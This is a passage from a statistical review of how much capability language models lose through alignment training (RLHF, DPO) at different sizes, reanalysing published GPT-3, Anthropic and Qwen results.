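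*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) provides the best support for the claim that small models lose more. It compares models of several sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, before and after RLHF. It reports "severe" alignment taxes in the smaller models. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on tests without worked examples in the prompt and stayed about the same on tests with them.

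The main plot shows average accuracy at each model size on seven benchmarks: MMLU, Lambada, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and TriviaQA. With the usual test sets and a flip rate of 20%, the average drop would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, and the difference between the drops at two sizes would have one of about 0.55. A difference of 1.6 points would be detectable with 80% power. More than half of the variance comes from OpenBookQA, which has only 500 questions (own calculation). If small models lost several points, as "severe" suggests, noise from the choice of questions can't explain why they lost more than large ones.

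A floor effect can't explain why the small models lost more. Five of the seven benchmarks are four-option multiple-choice tests, where scores near chance would make the small models' average loss look smaller than it is. If the small models still lost more, the true difference between small and large models' losses could be larger than the plot shows.

Answer format is a more plausible source of bias. The large models' gains disappeared when the prompt included worked examples, so they may have come partly from learning the expected format. TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge without answer options, was the only benchmark on which the larger models did not improve.

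Bai and colleagues suggest that size would matter because earlier experiments found that larger models learn more effectively from additional training and forget much less of what they already know. They also warn that conclusions from small models may not carry over to large ones.

### In GPT-3, the largest model often lost the most

Ouyang and colleagues aligned GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and published exact scores for each size. The next table compares the original models with those trained by RLHF without mixing in pretraining updates to limit capability losses. It covers every capability test with usable scores, in the version with worked examples in the prompt.

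| Test | Questions | Drop, 1.3B | Drop, 6B | Drop, 175B | Gap (1.3B minus 175B) | SE of the gap | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 11,873 | 10.75 | 9.99 | 17.80 | −7.05 | 0.9 | −7.9 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 10,042 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 3.2 | −1.2 | 0.9 | −1.3 |
| DROP (reading) | 9,536 | 3.82 | 2.97 | 7.49 | −3.67 | 0.9 | −4.0 |
| QuAC (reading, in conversation) | 7,306 | 4.21 | 1.15 | 9.38 | −5.17 | 1.1 | −4.6 |
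| French to English | 1,500 | 9.72 | 5.53 | 13.35 | −3.63 | unknown | |
| SST (sentiment) | 872 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| RTE (inference) | 277 | −2.1 | 9.7 | −9.7 | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| WSC (pronouns) | 104 | −3.8 | 5.8 | 14.4 | −18.2 | 9.1 | −2.0 |

(Own calculation from the published scores, using the cautious unpaired formula and independent questions. Drops and gaps in points; negative drops are gains. A negative gap means that the 175B model lost more.)

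The 175B model lost more than the 1.3B model on six of the eight tests. Three of the gaps, all in reading comprehension, remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the seven gaps that can be tested. The small model's extra loss has a z-score above 1.96 only on SST, and that gap is not significant after the correction. The translation gap can't be tested because the team's software did not report error bars for translation. The paper's figures show 95% intervals for the other individual scores.

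The pattern is similar without worked examples. The 1.3B model lost 6.6 points on SQuADv2 and 3.0 on DROP, while the 175B model lost 20.6 and 14.5.

The 175B model started with higher scores than the 1.3B model, but its losses were also larger as a share of its starting score. On SQuADv2 with worked examples, the 175B model lost 26% and the 1.3B model lost 18%. The losses were 21% and 15% on DROP, and 21% and 12% on QuAC (own calculation).

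The error bars for the three reading tests don't account for clustering by passage. If the design effect of about 9.3 from Miller's DROP scores applied fully to the gaps, only the SQuADv2 gap would remain significant with worked examples (z = −2.6), while both the SQuADv2 and DROP gaps would remain significant without them (z = −5.1 and −4.8, own calculation). Applying the full design effect is probably too pessimistic for before-and-after differences.

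Noise from training is harder to dismiss because the table gives one score per model and test, with no spread across seeds. The SQuADv2 gap with worked examples would stop being significant if the standard deviation between training runs exceeded 2.5 points, even if the questions were independent. The limit is 1.7 points for QuAC and 1.2 for DROP (own calculation). The six tests on which the 175B model lost more share one training run, so they aren't independent confirmations.

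The three models differed in training as well as size. Before reinforcement learning, the supervised stage used batches of 32 examples for the two smaller models and 8 for the largest, with a different learning rate for each size. The team was able to try only two reinforcement-learning rates at 175B, compared with a wider search at the smaller sizes. All three models learned from the same 6B reward model. These training choices may help explain why the 6B model lost less than both others on five of the eight tests.

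Training can also change a model's SQuADv2 score without changing its reading comprehension. The prompt instructs the model to answer "Not in background" when the passage lacks the information, and training can make the model more or less likely to give that answer.

With the pretraining updates mixed in, the gap on HellaSwag reversed. When prompted with worked examples, all three models improved, by 0.9, 1.7 and 2.9 points from smallest to largest. The 175B model gained 2.0 points more than the 1.3B model, a difference with a z-score of 2.2 that would not be significant after correcting for all the tests (own calculation). HellaSwag is the only benchmark in the table that Bai and colleagues also used, and this result fits the pattern they reported. How the loss changes with size may therefore depend on the training recipe and the skill tested.

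Canale's review lists no result in which the alignment tax grows with model size, but GPT-3's scores after plain RLHF are a clear example of one. He cites the GPT-3 study only to show that the tax exists and what effect the remedy has.

### Later comparisons don't settle the question

Some newer studies cover several sizes of one model family, though few were designed to compare capability losses. The study of DPO variants, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. DPO raised their GSM8K scores by 14.4, 17.9, 3.8 and 8.0 points, respectively. The preference data came from GSM8K's own training problems, so these gains don't measure an alignment tax. The strict answer matching described earlier also lowered the 3B scores. In addition, the 0.5B model received no worked examples, while the 1.5B and 7B models received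 eight.

The study's scores on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and Winogrande offer a better test. At 1.5B, every method's average across the three stayed within 0.29 points of the original model's. At 7B, the best and worst methods differed by 0.71 points. The paper concludes that the training did not harm general abilities at either size.

That conclusion doesn't rule out a modest gap between sizes. Even if only 5% of answers flipped, these three benchmarks couldn't reliably detect a gap smaller than 1.2 points (own calculation). The main experiment also trained the two sizes differently, updating all the weights of the 1.5B model but only a small set of added weights in the 7B model (a method called LoRA). Both methods gave similar GSM8K scores at 3B, but that doesn't show that they cause equal losses elsewhere.

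In Hu and colleagues' comparison of base and instruction-tuned models, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by 0.6 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.5 points in Qwen2.5-7B. If the researchers used all 12,032 questions, the gap of 0.1 points has a 95% interval from −1.1 to 1.3 under Wang's rule (own calculation), so the small model could have lost about a point more or a point less than the larger one. The developer may also have tuned the two models differently.

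The MT-Bench ratings from the λ experiment are weak evidence against the claim that small models lose more than large ones. Only Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two larger models, had a lower follow-up rating after DPO.

Lin and colleagues extended their work from OpenLLaMA-3B to Mistral-7B, but these models come from different developers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

*The Alignment Veto* (2025) compares 17 aligned models and finds no significant correlation between model size and "safety tax" (r = 0.17, p = 0.52). This tax is the additional share of questions a model refuses when the topic is sensitive, so it doesn't measure lost accuracy. The correlation is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −0.35 to 0.61 (own calculation). Within two model families, the extra refusals increased with each stage of alignment training, which suggests that the training method matters.

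The same training recipe may not make models of different sizes equally safe. In a pilot experiment on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Canale measured how much training each model needed to reach a fixed safety target. The compute needed to correct risky stated attitudes grew as model size to the power of 0.48. The largest model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest, so it would need about 11 times as much compute.

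Each training example takes roughly 144 times as much compute in the largest model, so that model would reach the target with about one-thirteenth as many examples (own calculation). The trend steepened at larger sizes, so the factor of 13 is only a rough guide. If both models train on the same data, the large one may get far more training than it needs and so lose more capability. Canale therefore defines capability loss at a fixed level of safety, but his pilot doesn't measure that loss, only the training effort.
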